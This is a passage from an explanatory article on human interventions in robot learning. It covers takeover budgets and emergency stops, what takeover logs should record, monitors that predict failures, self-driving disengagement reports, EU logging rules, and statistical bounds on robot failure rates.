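at 95% confidence, or nearly one damaging episode in a hundred. The policy also changes throughout training, so a single rate is only a rough description. To measure what the supervisor contributes, researchers would have to repeat the training without one, under the same force and motion limits. Cheap dummy parts would make that affordable.

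### Why an emergency stop should not use up the budget

With a hard cap on takeovers, an operator who has used them all to help a weak policy could no longer stop the arm from crushing a camera, so emergency stops have to be exempt. A limit can do harm even if no software enforces it. The participant in *Somatic Safety* hesitated to intervene and spoil a dancer's fun, and researchers who know that a low intervention rate will be their headline result may also wait a little too long to take over.

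*UniIntervene++* sensibly keeps human takeover separate from the scheduler's options and lets it interrupt any of them without a penalty. The operator uses the same SpaceMouse for ordinary corrections and safety overrides, so the log needs a label to separate them. The override also works only while the control software responds, so a laboratory still needs a stop button that works without that software.

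If stops don't count toward the cap, an operator who has run out of corrections could still press the stop button to end hopeless attempts and save robot time. Factories have a related problem, and IBF Solutions notes that the 2025 standard requires a separate "normal stop" partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Robot training could make the same distinction by counting stops that end hopeless attempts toward the cap, while always allowing stops for hazards and recording the reason.

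### When rescue hides the hazard

The opposing argument is that if people always rescue a robot, it never learns what would have happened without them. The rescues leave gaps in the critic's data, which become a safety problem once the operator leaves, because the policy may repeat a dangerous movement with nobody there to stop it.

The Pong experiment supports part of this argument. After the agent had mastered the game, with every catastrophe blocked and penalised, it still attempted about one per 80 episodes. Without the Blocker, those attempts would have become real catastrophes. But Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that was free to cause catastrophes and received a large penalty for each one. It never stopped causing them either, though it caused far fewer than an agent without oversight.

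The cause appears to be forgetting. As the agent got better at avoiding catastrophes, it had fewer reminders of how bad they were. Even after it had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always choose its most likely action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions. When it chose actions the same way but kept learning, it attempted about one per 13 episodes. A policy's safety can therefore depend on when training ends. Robots that learn from a replay buffer may forget less, because they keep training on old experience, but only if the buffer contains the hazard.

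Researchers can let the robot make minor mistakes, such as brushing the card against the rim with limited force, while blocking serious ones and recording them as bad outcomes. Penalizing takeovers, as *RLIF* and *Res-HIL* do, achieves this at least roughly, but it misses any hazard that the operator overlooks. This gap matters most for methods such as HACO, which Mo and colleagues describe as learning from interventions without explicitly using the task reward.

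Physical limits can hide hazards too. A policy that trains with a 20 N limit may learn to push as hard as the controller allows, because doing so never broke anything. If someone later installs a stiffer controller to speed up the work, the same actions can crush the part. The limits should therefore stay in place after training unless someone retests the policy without them. Saunders and colleagues likewise keep the Blocker supervising the agent for as long as it runs.

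## What do records of takeovers reveal about how a policy fails?

A record of takeovers shows when a person judged that the robot needed help. If the record is detailed enough, developers can use it to see which failures recur and which ones training has removed. It can't show failures that nobody noticed, or what the robot would have done if the person had waited.

### What a useful log contains

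A learning algorithm needs little more than the actions and a flag for who was in control. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, store the state, action, reward and such a flag at every step. To diagnose failures, the survey *Physical AI* recommends also keeping the policy's original action, the command that remained after any safety filter, the person's change, the resulting motion, the reason for the takeover, its start and end times, and what happened afterwards. For example, if the policy commands a 3 cm push and a safety limit cuts it to 1 cm, a log of only the executed motion would make the policy look gentler than it is.

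The log should also include the task phase, the operator, the policy version, and several seconds of video and sensor data from before the takeover. The policy version changes quickly in online learning. The mobile robot used by Gong and colleagues loads the latest policy every 50 steps, or five seconds, so ten versions can act in one 50-second attempt. Developers therefore have to group versions into blocks, such as one for every ten minutes of training.

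Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI*, uses the example of a robot washing a cup. An operator might prevent a drop, reposition the cup or finish the wash, and each reveals something different about the policy. The survey counts any success after a takeover as assisted, even if the robot completes the last part alone. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also recommends recording the purpose of each intervention. Otherwise developers may count the same takeover as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence of how autonomous the robot is.

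### A small invented log

Suppose that a robot practises inserting a memory card, and developers save three versions of its policy along the way. Each version makes 50 attempts under supervision. Three of the log entries might look like this:

| | Entry 12 | Entry 47 | Entry 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Phase | Aligning | Pressing | Pressing |
| Time into the attempt | 3.2 s | 6.1 s | 5.8 s |
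| Operator | A | A | B |
| Stated reason | Card drifting left | Card tilting | Card tilting |
| Correction | Lifted and realigned | Eased off and levelled | Eased off and levelled |
| Duration | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Outcome | Timed out | Robot finished | Robot finished |

Each entry would also link to the video and the state data. In this log, attempts that need help with alignment run out of time before the pressing phase. The next table shows how many attempts reached each phase and how many of those needed a takeover there.

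| Phase | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Pressing | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All takeovers | 34 | 18 | 10 |

The total fell by 71%, and all of the improvement came from alignment. Tilting during the press is a persistent failure mode. Its raw count more than doubled, but only because more attempts reached the press, so the table divides each count by the number of attempts that reached that phase.

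The numbers are too small to show whether pressing got slightly better or worse, because four takeovers in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate between 6% and 44%. The numbers are enough, though, to show that more of the same training is unlikely to fix the problem soon. The developers could start attempts just before the press and collect corrections there, much as the floor operators in *HELP* reset robots to situations where they have seen the policy fail. The developers should also check whether operator B supervised only version 3, because a change of operator could hide a change in the policy.

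Comparing policy versions can also reveal a failure that training has introduced. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, tested a two-armed robot that assembles sandwiches from six ingredients. In 20 test sandwiches, the original policy never went back for an ingredient it had already placed. After training that gave extra weight to the human-controlled steps, the policy did so four times in 20 sandwiches, and adding more corrections didn't stop the error. It disappeared when the researchers also used a learned critic to give less weight to the robot's own poor actions. The counts are small and the tests took place in separate sessions, but a log without policy versions could not have shown the pattern.

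### Where takeovers happen and where failures begin

Gong and colleagues report that takeovers were concentrated in the critical phases of their tasks. This is partly because they told operators to step in just before a failure, for example when the robot was releasing the bread.

The cause of a failure often came before the point where the failure became visible. Before online training, the policy failed 10 of 20 unassisted attempts at placing bread on a plate. In six of them the robot's wheeled base was in the wrong position, and in the other four the gripper released the bread at the wrong height. The policy also failed 11 of 20 attempts at sweeping litter, seven of them because the base had drifted and the broom and dustpan no longer lined up. The base therefore caused 13 of the 21 failures, although an operator would have seen most of them as problems with the hands. Developers who grouped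 takeovers only by phase might have spent their time on the gripper.

To find the cause, someone has to work backwards from the takeover. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) replayed logs alongside video from several angles and assigned each failed trial to its earliest causal error. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) instead uses the earliest error that remained unresolved. If the robot fumbles a grasp, recovers and then misses the shelf, this rule assigns the failure to the placement. That makes sense for unassisted attempts, but it would distort a takeover log by passing over errors that the operator repaired, so the earliest error is the better choice for takeovers.

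People don't always agree on how to label a failure. In a check of 30 failed attempts for *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, three reviewers chose between planning, navigation and manipulation. They were unanimous on 13 of the 15 failures in the manipulation category. Finer categories would probably produce more disagreement.

### Sorting failures automatically

Reviewing video by hand takes too long for a large fleet. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) automate this in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. Their software takes the images from around the time of a failure and drops any that look nearly the same as the last one kept. A vision-language model then writes an explanation of what went wrong. A second model sorts the explanations into groups several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one set of categories. It assigns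 each failure to a category and flags any that fit none of them.

They tested the explanations on kitchen-task recordings that experts had already labelled. A language model judged that 76% of the explanations agreed with the experts' on 100 simulated failures, but only 57% on 30 failures of a real robot. With agreement that low, the categories can help people choose which videos to watch first, but shouldn't be the basis for deciding what to retrain. They are still more informative than those from an older text-sorting method, which produced groups such as "robot planning failures" and "robot task failures".

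The software also needs the time of the failure. A takeover log could supply an approximate time, but the images would then have to start early enough to show the cause.

### Learning to predict takeovers

Developers can also use the log to train a monitor that calls a person before something goes wrong. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) label the states just before each takeover as failures, so the monitor has examples of failure to learn from without the robot having to drop or break anything. While the robot is operating, the monitor predicts 200 possible continuations, each ten steps long, and estimates whether they lead to a state like the ones labeled as failures. It calls a person if at least five of the last ten states look dangerous, or if the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

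To see whether the monitor agreed with people, the researchers had an operator supervise the robot and compared the steps that each had flagged:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{steps flagged by both}}{\text{steps flagged by either}}$$

The overlap between the steps flagged by the person and by the monitor was between 0.21 and 0.32 on the four tasks, while none of three earlier monitors exceeded 0.20. An overlap of 0.28 is modest; when each flags 100 steps, both flag about 44 of the same ones. Only one person supervised each task, so the monitor may also have learned that person's habits.

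Even so, it was useful. By the third round of training, the robot and the person together completed 83–100% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 58–88% when ThriftyDAgger made the requests and the number of interventions was similar. The researchers noticed that ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success tended to rise as a task progressed, so a fixed threshold gave false alarms early on and missed failures near the end.

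Their 2024 system, Sirius-Fleet, extends the idea to 12 simulated and 10 real tasks. Its monitor becomes less sensitive to unfamiliar states in tasks where people intervene less, on the assumption that the policy has improved. This could create a harmful feedback loop. After the first round, a person watches only when the monitor raises an alert, so a failure that the monitor misses leads to no takeover. This lowers the intervention rate, which makes the monitor even less sensitive. Liu and colleagues report that the robot and the person together succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on average, so any such loop did little damage over three rounds. A longer deployment would need occasional periods of full supervision to check for one.

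Sa and colleagues recorded 134 supervised attempts at making sandwiches, with 333 takeovers. They set aside 24 attempts for testing and trained their monitor partly on the takeovers in the rest. Because operators react late, the researchers moved the start of each failure to 1.5 seconds before the takeover and left the preceding 3.5 seconds unlabelled. The monitor anticipated 95% of takeovers, compared with 35% when trained on hand-labelled mistakes alone, and the median warning time doubled to 2.4 seconds. Both versions raised false alarms on 5% of normal frames, or about three minutes of alarms in an hour of trouble-free work.

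These results measure how well the monitor predicts the operator's takeovers, since, as Sa and colleagues acknowledge, takeovers were used as the test labels. If an operator never reacts to a torn lettuce leaf, the monitor isn't penalized for ignoring torn leaves. They also found that predictions lagged the true failure by several seconds, so a warning can come before the takeover and still be too late to prevent the mistake.

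### A supervisor that is itself a model

In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the human supervisor with a general-purpose vision-language model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family. Their system, RoboHarness-Zero, watches a VLA policy carry out simulated kitchen tasks. When the robot stops making progress or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor usually rewords the instruction first. If the robot keeps failing, the supervisor can steer it for a limited number of steps and then hand control back.

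Before testing the supervisor, the researchers examined 193 failures of the policy running on its own and labelled the earliest visible error in each. They weighted the results to represent all 893 failures in that evaluation.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 24% | Picked up a banana instead of a chicken drumstick |
| Step skipped, repeated or left unfinished | 19% | Shut the toaster oven with the kebab still on the plate |
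| Physical failure on a task it sometimes completes | 38% | Released a pitcher, which tipped over and fell |
| Physical failure on a task it never completed | 15% | Could not lift toast out of the toaster |
| Ran out of time or broke a task rule | 4% | |

Even with full simulator records, labelling wasn't completely reliable. When the researchers relabelled 45 failures, they reached a definite answer for 44 and gave 38 of those the same label as before.

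The categories also helped predict whether supervision would work. The stronger of two supervisors, GPT-6 Astra, rescued 22 of 40 attempts in which the policy had failed physically at a task it could sometimes do, but only 2 of 10 attempts at tasks the policy had never completed. The policy probably lacks a skill needed for those tasks, which a brief takeover doesn't supply.

A separate audit followed individual failures in 80 attempts supervised by the other model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It found 35 cases in which a skill, such as a grasp, failed and the supervisor then intervened. The supervisor noticed these failures but usually did not repair them. The robot recovered in 11 cases and left the step unfinished in 22, and the result was unclear in two. It recovered in nine of the 25 cases where the supervisor took control, and in two of the ten where the supervisor only changed the instruction.

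Astra did better in the main evaluation. In 35 cases, the first intervention came straight after a recorded error, and the robot later completed the affected step in 20 of them. That evaluation covered a wider range of tasks, so the difference between 11 and 20 doesn't measure how much better Astra is. Records of human takeovers should also include whether the robot later completed the affected step. If a log ends when the person lets go, readers can't tell whether the takeover fixed the problem.

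### What would have happened without the takeover?

A takeover cuts short the record of what the policy would have done on its own. For example, if the operator steps in as the card begins to tilt, nobody learns whether the policy would have levelled it.

In simulation, researchers can run the same attempt with and without a supervisor. From the same 200 starting positions, the kitchen policy succeeded 115 times alone and 141 times with Astra supervising. With supervision, 37 failures became successes and 11 successes became failures, and Astra had taken control in nine of those 11. However, the policy also failed in all 11 scenes when Shen and colleagues ran it again without a supervisor, repeating the original instruction at regular intervals. In that run, it succeeded in 17 scenes that it had failed the first time. One alternative run is evidently not enough to show what a takeover changed.

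*RESCUE* deals with this by restoring the same simulated moment 4 to 16 times and letting the attempt continue under small random disturbances. It also calculates how much time needless interventions waste. If every alarm stops the robot and resets the scene, even a detector that spots each failure immediately saves time overall only if it raises false alarms on no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts. Stopping an attempt that would have failed saves its remaining time, but stopping one that would have succeeded wastes the time already spent and adds a reset. A monitor that looked for lack of progress, tuned to a false-alarm rate of about 5%, made completing a task take more time than never intervening. A nervous operator who ends attempts early could have the same effect. The calculation doesn't cover a brief correction that lets the attempt continue, or a failure that breaks something.

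Nobody can return a real robot and its surroundings to exactly the state they were in before a takeover, but the log can record more of what the policy planned to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the policy's planned motion and can take over before a mistake happens. The policy keeps producing plans during the takeover, and the log pairs them with what the person did instead. The first rejected plan is good evidence of what was about to happen. Later plans are weaker evidence, because by then the person has moved the robot to places it might never have reached by itself.

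Some failures never appear in takeover records because the operator doesn't notice them. A card with a damaged contact looks correctly seated, and the operator of the bolting robot described earlier didn't notice the robot colliding with itself. The people in *Q-OIL* tended to step in after progress had stalled. A stall lasts long enough to see, but a connector can crack in a tenth of a second. A log full of stalls may therefore reflect which failures people notice more than which are most common.

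Developers can estimate how many failures are missing from the takeover log by inspecting a random sample of attempts in which nobody intervened. If three of 50 cards from apparently successful attempts turn out to be damaged, the policy has a failure mode that the log doesn't contain.

### California's record of self-driving cars

Companies testing self-driving cars faced the same problems in public. Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test on its roads to report "disengagements", cases in which the system detects a failure and gives up control or the test driver has to take over for safety. The annual reports list the miles driven and, for each disengagement, the date, the type of road, who or what ended autonomous driving and a short explanation. They don't include the video or sensor data needed to check the explanation.

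The number of failures in a record of takeovers can depend on what counts as a failure. Google's first report covered 424,331 miles up to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements, about one every 1,240 miles. In 272 of them the car had detected a fault, and in 69 the driver had taken over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator, using predictions of how the car and other road users would have behaved, and the car hit something in 13 of the replays.

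Each company decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. *Autonomous Vehicles' Disengagements* (2018), by Favarò, Eurich and Nader, found that inconsistent reporting made it hard to compare companies. Driving conditions also differed. A car on quiet roads needs fewer takeovers than an equally good one in central San Francisco, and a company that tells its drivers to take over early records more takeovers than one that tells them to wait. Publishing the count also gives companies a reason to intervene less, or to classify fewer takeovers as necessary.

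Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, later published simulated outcomes alongside real ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers more than six million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. It lists 47 collisions or lighter contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulations of what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. These records are much more informative than a count of disengagements because they describe how serious each event would have been. But the simulated outcomes depend on how well Waymo's simulator predicts other drivers, which outsiders can't easily check.

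In April 2025, California's regulators proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving. They also proposed collecting data on hard braking and on vehicles that get stuck in traffic, which can happen when there is no driver to take over. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police officers issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice records a failure that an officer noticed, whether or not the car's own system detected it.

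### What EU law requires machines to record

Two EU laws contain record-keeping duties that could apply to learning robots, but neither duty has taken effect as of December 2026. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to log data relating to an "intervention" and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market. The log must be available for five years after each upload.

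The regulation's section on protection against corruption requires a machine to collect evidence of legitimate or illegitimate interventions in its software, where "intervention" most naturally means a change to the software. An operator who takes over with a SpaceMouse changes the robot's motion but not its software, so this rule does not require a log of takeovers. A separate rule covers safety systems that rely on software, such as one that stops the arm when someone approaches, and requires data on their safety-related decisions to remain available for a year. That data could include an automatic stop, but not an ordinary correction to a poor grasp.

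The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes software that checks companies' documents against these duties. It looks for the system's identity, a link to the system version, the time, the input, the output and the operator. Those fields would cover part of the log described above, but not the video before a takeover or the operator's reason for it. The Act focuses on events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. A takeover to prevent an injury fits that description much better than a routine correction during training.

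The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so many laboratory training sessions will remain outside it after those dates.

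## What does a falling intervention rate prove?

A falling intervention rate proves that the operator is taking over less. In the HIL-SERL paper, Luo and colleagues go further and treat a rate near zero as a sign that the policy works autonomously. That inference is reasonable only if the operator, the instructions and the task stayed the same, and even then the policy may be failing.

On the cable task, for example, *ReF-HIL* reports 90% autonomous success and no human control, both averaged over the latest 20 episodes. Two of those episodes must therefore have failed without anyone stepping in.

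### Other reasons for the rate to fall

The intervention rate may fall because the operator has changed, not the policy. People get tired, and they trust a robot more after it has succeeded ten times in a row. HIL-SERL's operators also deliberately take over less often as the success rate rises, so part of the decline reflects a decision about how to train. To check whether the operator has changed, researchers can save an early version of the policy and bring it back near the end of the session without telling the operator. If the operator took over in 60% of that version's attempts at the start but only 40% near the end, the operator has become more tolerant.

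A cap on interventions can also make the rate fall. Once the cap is reached, the rate drops to zero however badly the robot performs, so the log should record how many interventions remain and every request or takeover that the software blocked. When a method uses a target rate, as ThriftyDAgger does, lowering the target can reduce the number of requests even if the robot has not improved.

Easier starting positions also lower the intervention rate. Suppose a policy needs help in 80% of attempts from the far side of a table and never from the near side. If the person resetting the parts uses both sides equally at first but later uses the far side only once in ten attempts, the share of attempts with a takeover falls from 40% to 8%, even though the policy has learned nothing. Testing the early and late versions of the policy from the same fixed set of positions would reveal this.

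The operator's instructions may also have changed, perhaps informally, after a colleague said the robot needs more room to explore. An operator who waits until progress stops takes over less often than one who steps in just before a failure, because the robot sometimes recovers in the meantime. To measure the difference, the operator can supervise the same frozen policy under both instructions, in random order.

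Finally, the policy may have replaced visible failures with hidden ones. For example, it may have stopped jamming memory cards against the rim but started scraping their contacts as it seats them. The operator then sees fewer reasons to take over. Running a memory test on cards from early and late in the session would reveal the change.

### Success with help and success without it

Success rates recorded during training have a different problem, because an attempt that the operator rescued may count as a success. HG-DAgger's success rate fluctuated during training. In the caption to HIL-SERL's learning curves, Luo and colleagues note that the policy's true success rate was probably lower than the curve shows, because frequent interventions led to successes. In separate tests, the HG-DAgger policy inserted the memory card in 29 of 100 attempts and fitted the flexible belt over its pulleys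 in only 2 of 100.

The size of the error depends on what the policy would have done without help. Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts under supervision. The operator leaves 60 alone, of which 54 succeed, and steps in during the other 40, of which 36 succeed. A curve that counts every success shows 90%. Without help, the policy would have succeeded in between 54 and 94 attempts, depending on how many of those 40 it would have completed. Leaving out the 40 assisted attempts gives 90% again (54 of 60), but it removes the attempts that looked worst to the operator. *ReF-HIL* counts only unassisted successes, which would give 54% here. This is cautious, but it counts every unnecessary takeover as a failure.

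A policy can also look worse during training than it is. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned robot policies with reinforcement learning on real hardware. They note that their training curves underestimate the finished policy's performance because they include random exploration, which that policy doesn't need. They still use the curves to track progress because frequent testing on a real robot is impractical.

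A separate test in which nobody may correct the robot avoids both errors. The operator can still stop the robot, but a stopped attempt counts as a failure. HIL-SERL reports 100 such trials on almost every task, and *ReF-HIL* reports 60 per task. In *ReF-HIL*'s plug-insertion task, takeovers had fallen to zero by the end of training, but the final policy succeeded in 55 of 60 test attempts (91.7%). The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3% to 18%.

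### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a perfect test score leaves room for failures. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
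| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Its robots also assembled a whole IKEA shelf in all ten attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

To show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. That takes more than eight hours if an attempt and its reset last ten seconds, and 50 hours if they last a minute. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

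GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, give the general formula for $k$ failures in $N$ trials. The upper bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is

$$\hat p_{\max} = \mathcal{B}_{1-\delta}(k+1,\,N-k)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the quantile function of the beta distribution. With no failures and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives the values in the table. With one failure in 20, it gives 21.6%. A two-sided interval allows for error in both directions, and for 19 successes in 20 it runs from about 75% to 99.9%. A paper that reports "95% success" from 20 trials may thus be describing a policy that fails one time in four.

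These are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which come directly from the binomial distribution. Other methods give slightly different answers. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that puts the lower limit for ten successes in ten at 72%, compared with 69% for the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes the Clopper–Pearson bound as looser than necessary and discusses alternatives that need fewer trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adds many simulated trials to a small number of real ones to save robot time. With any of these methods, 20 real trials are far too few to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, unless they are combined with trials from a simulator that predicts real outcomes very well.

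The formulas also assume that the trials are independent and that the policy doesn't change. GS and colleagues work in simulation, where they can draw a new random starting state for every trial. On a real table, trials from the same position often end the same way. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, five times each. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the starting position fully determined the result, 20 clean trials from four randomly chosen positions would count as only four, and the upper bound would rise from 14% to 53%.

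Online learning violates the second assumption. The last 20 episodes of a training session come from a series of slightly different policies, and the final version may have acted in only one of them. People also tend to stop training when the results look good. A policy with a constant 10% failure rate will take about 72 attempts on average to produce 20 successes in a row. If the researchers stop at the first such streak, it doesn't support the 14% bound, because they would have kept going until they got one.

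### Testing a frozen policy

A sound test therefore starts by saving one version of the policy and switching learning off. The researchers then decide how many trials to run and write down what counts as success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called the attempt a failure and the third a success. They recommend that the person who designed the task write the criteria and that someone else do the scoring, because this makes ambiguities easier to spot. They also recommend keeping scoring away from the people who gave the demonstrations, who know how to set up the scene in the robot's favour.

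Researchers comparing an early version with a late one should alternate between them in the same session, from matched starting positions, without telling the evaluator which one is running. This prevents the evaluator's expectations or a change in daylight from favouring the later version. A small difference still takes many trials to confirm. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts, and estimated an 11% chance that the second was actually better.

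The test should cover the conditions in which the robot will work, including different lighting, objects and positions, with separate results for each. In *RL-100*, Lei and colleagues took policies that had succeeded in every standard test and changed the task without retraining them. The success rate fell to 90% when the robot poured water instead of nuts and to 80% when it folded a towel of an unfamiliar shape.

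The evaluator should also log near misses, such as collisions, dropped parts that the robot picked up again, and unusually high forces. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a checklist for this, and one of their policies for a pancake task hit something in 2 of 17 attempts. Near misses are more common than failures, so a change in their number shows up after fewer trials. GS and colleagues are stricter about safety and count an attempt as a failure if the robot either misses its goal or exceeds a set limit on unsafe behaviour. Under this rule, a policy also can't look safe by giving up early.

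Test results apply only to the version of the policy that was tested. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that train and test robot policies, in which a policy's measured quality is no longer valid once the policy changes. It should also stop being valid when the surroundings change. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before Kress-Gazit and colleagues' laboratory was reorganised, and in none of 8 attempts afterwards from the same starting arrangements. If the policy's chance of success had not changed, a difference this large would occur only about once in 500 times.

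Frequent re-testing is a heavy burden when a robot never stops learning. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, because designers can't foresee gradual wear and sudden surprises. The laboratory reorganisation supports that argument, since the frozen policy could not adapt. One compromise is to let a copy of the policy learn in the background while the robot runs the last version that passed its test. The copy replaces that version only after passing the same test. The robot still benefits from further learning, but each improvement reaches it after a delay.

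### Published long runs

In 2025 and 2026, several companies and research groups published long robot runs with little or no human help. Not all of these robots used reinforcement learning, but the runs show what this kind of evidence can establish.

The most complete academic example is *RL-100*, whose policies succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts. These attempts covered eight tasks and two versions of the policy, mostly with 50 attempts per combination. At 95% confidence, the average failure rate across this mix of tasks and versions is therefore below 0.3%, but the upper bound for a single combination with 50 attempts is 5.8%. For one version of the towel-folding policy, which had 250 attempts, the bound is 1.2%.

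Lei and colleagues also put their orange-juicing robot in a shopping mall, where it served customers for about seven hours without failure. By the same reasoning, if a robot needs no help for $T$ hours, the 95% upper bound on its intervention rate is about $3/T$ per hour. Seven hours without help are therefore compatible with needing help every 2.3 hours on average. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of eight-hour shifts would need no help, a company would have to record 59 shifts in a row without help, or about 470 hours.

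Physical Intelligence had its π\*0.6 model operate an espresso machine from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, fold 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home, and assemble 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. The company describes the runs as uninterrupted for hours. Even if all 59 boxes were flawless, the model's underlying failure rate on boxes could still be 5%.

Factory runs produce much larger samples. Over six days in June 2026, several G2 robots from the Chinese company Agibot handled 17,625 units on a livestreamed electronics inspection line. They worked for more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, according to *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026). That rate implies one or two failures. With two, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 2,800, which would meet the 1-in-1,000 standard if each unit was one independent attempt and the robots succeeded without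 human help.

In May 2026, the American company Figure extended a planned eight-hour livestream of robots sorting packages after what its founder called "zero failures" (TechRepublic, *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*). By the company's count, the robots had run for over 200 hours and sorted about 249,560 packages when Noqta published *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). No failures in that many packages would put the failure rate below 1 in 80,000. However, the roboticist Ayanna Howard saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the conveyor, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. "Failure" apparently meant that the work stopped, so the run is evidence of endurance but only weak evidence of accuracy.

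In a harder public test in November 2026, six Agibot G2 robots worked for 24 hours in an open convenience store in Shanghai. They worked through the lunch, evening and morning rushes, and a night shift from 22:00 to 06:55 without a human manager (新智元, *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸*, 2026). By the company's own count, the robots completed 1,730 tasks (孙 and 游, *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*, 2026). Nearly 40% of these were greeting customers. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks attempted. Four of the six robots passed. Of the others, one could not get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and one could not manage the shelves (Neely, *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, 2026).

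That same month, Xiaomi's humanoid robots completed an eight-hour shift sorting parts in its car factory. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, gives their success rate as 90.2% in March and 98% by July. Neely adds that Xiaomi reported no malfunctions during the shift but declined to say how many parts the robots sorted. If the success rate was still 98%, a shift of 500 parts would have included about ten failed attempts, none of which would count as a malfunction if the robots carried on.

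### Should the rate decide when a robot is ready?

The argument for using human interventions as a criterion is that the robot's owner has to pay for them. *Habilis-β* (2026) judges readiness for deployment partly by how long a robot can run without human help. The robot repeats its task, typically for an hour, and the researchers reset the scene only when necessary. They record an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator aborts the attempt. Because of the time limit, this measure depends less on the operator's patience than a training curve does. A continuous run also exposes problems that separate trials miss, such as parts that drift a little further out of place with each cycle. However, an hour is a short test, because a robot that needs help every 20 minutes on average could still complete it without an intervention.

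The counterargument is that a robot can do well in such a run and still be unprepared for real use. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that reliability at deployment differs fundamentally from strong performance in training or controlled tests. Drawing on experience with self-driving cars, it attributes reliability to safeguards throughout the system and its development, including ways to detect when a policy is about to fail. Neely, who advises companies on technology, recommends asking vendors how often a robot stops, what it does then, and who notices.

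Under either view, the rate can be used to plan staffing. If a robot needs help once every two hours under a fixed rule, its owner can work out how many robots one person can look after. The rate is a poor safety criterion because it gives every intervention the same weight. One robot might stop and wait with the part still in its gripper, while another calls for help after crushing a connector. Both could have the same rate, so deciding whether to deploy a robot also requires a limit on how often each kind of damage may occur, and enough trials to show that the robot stays below it.
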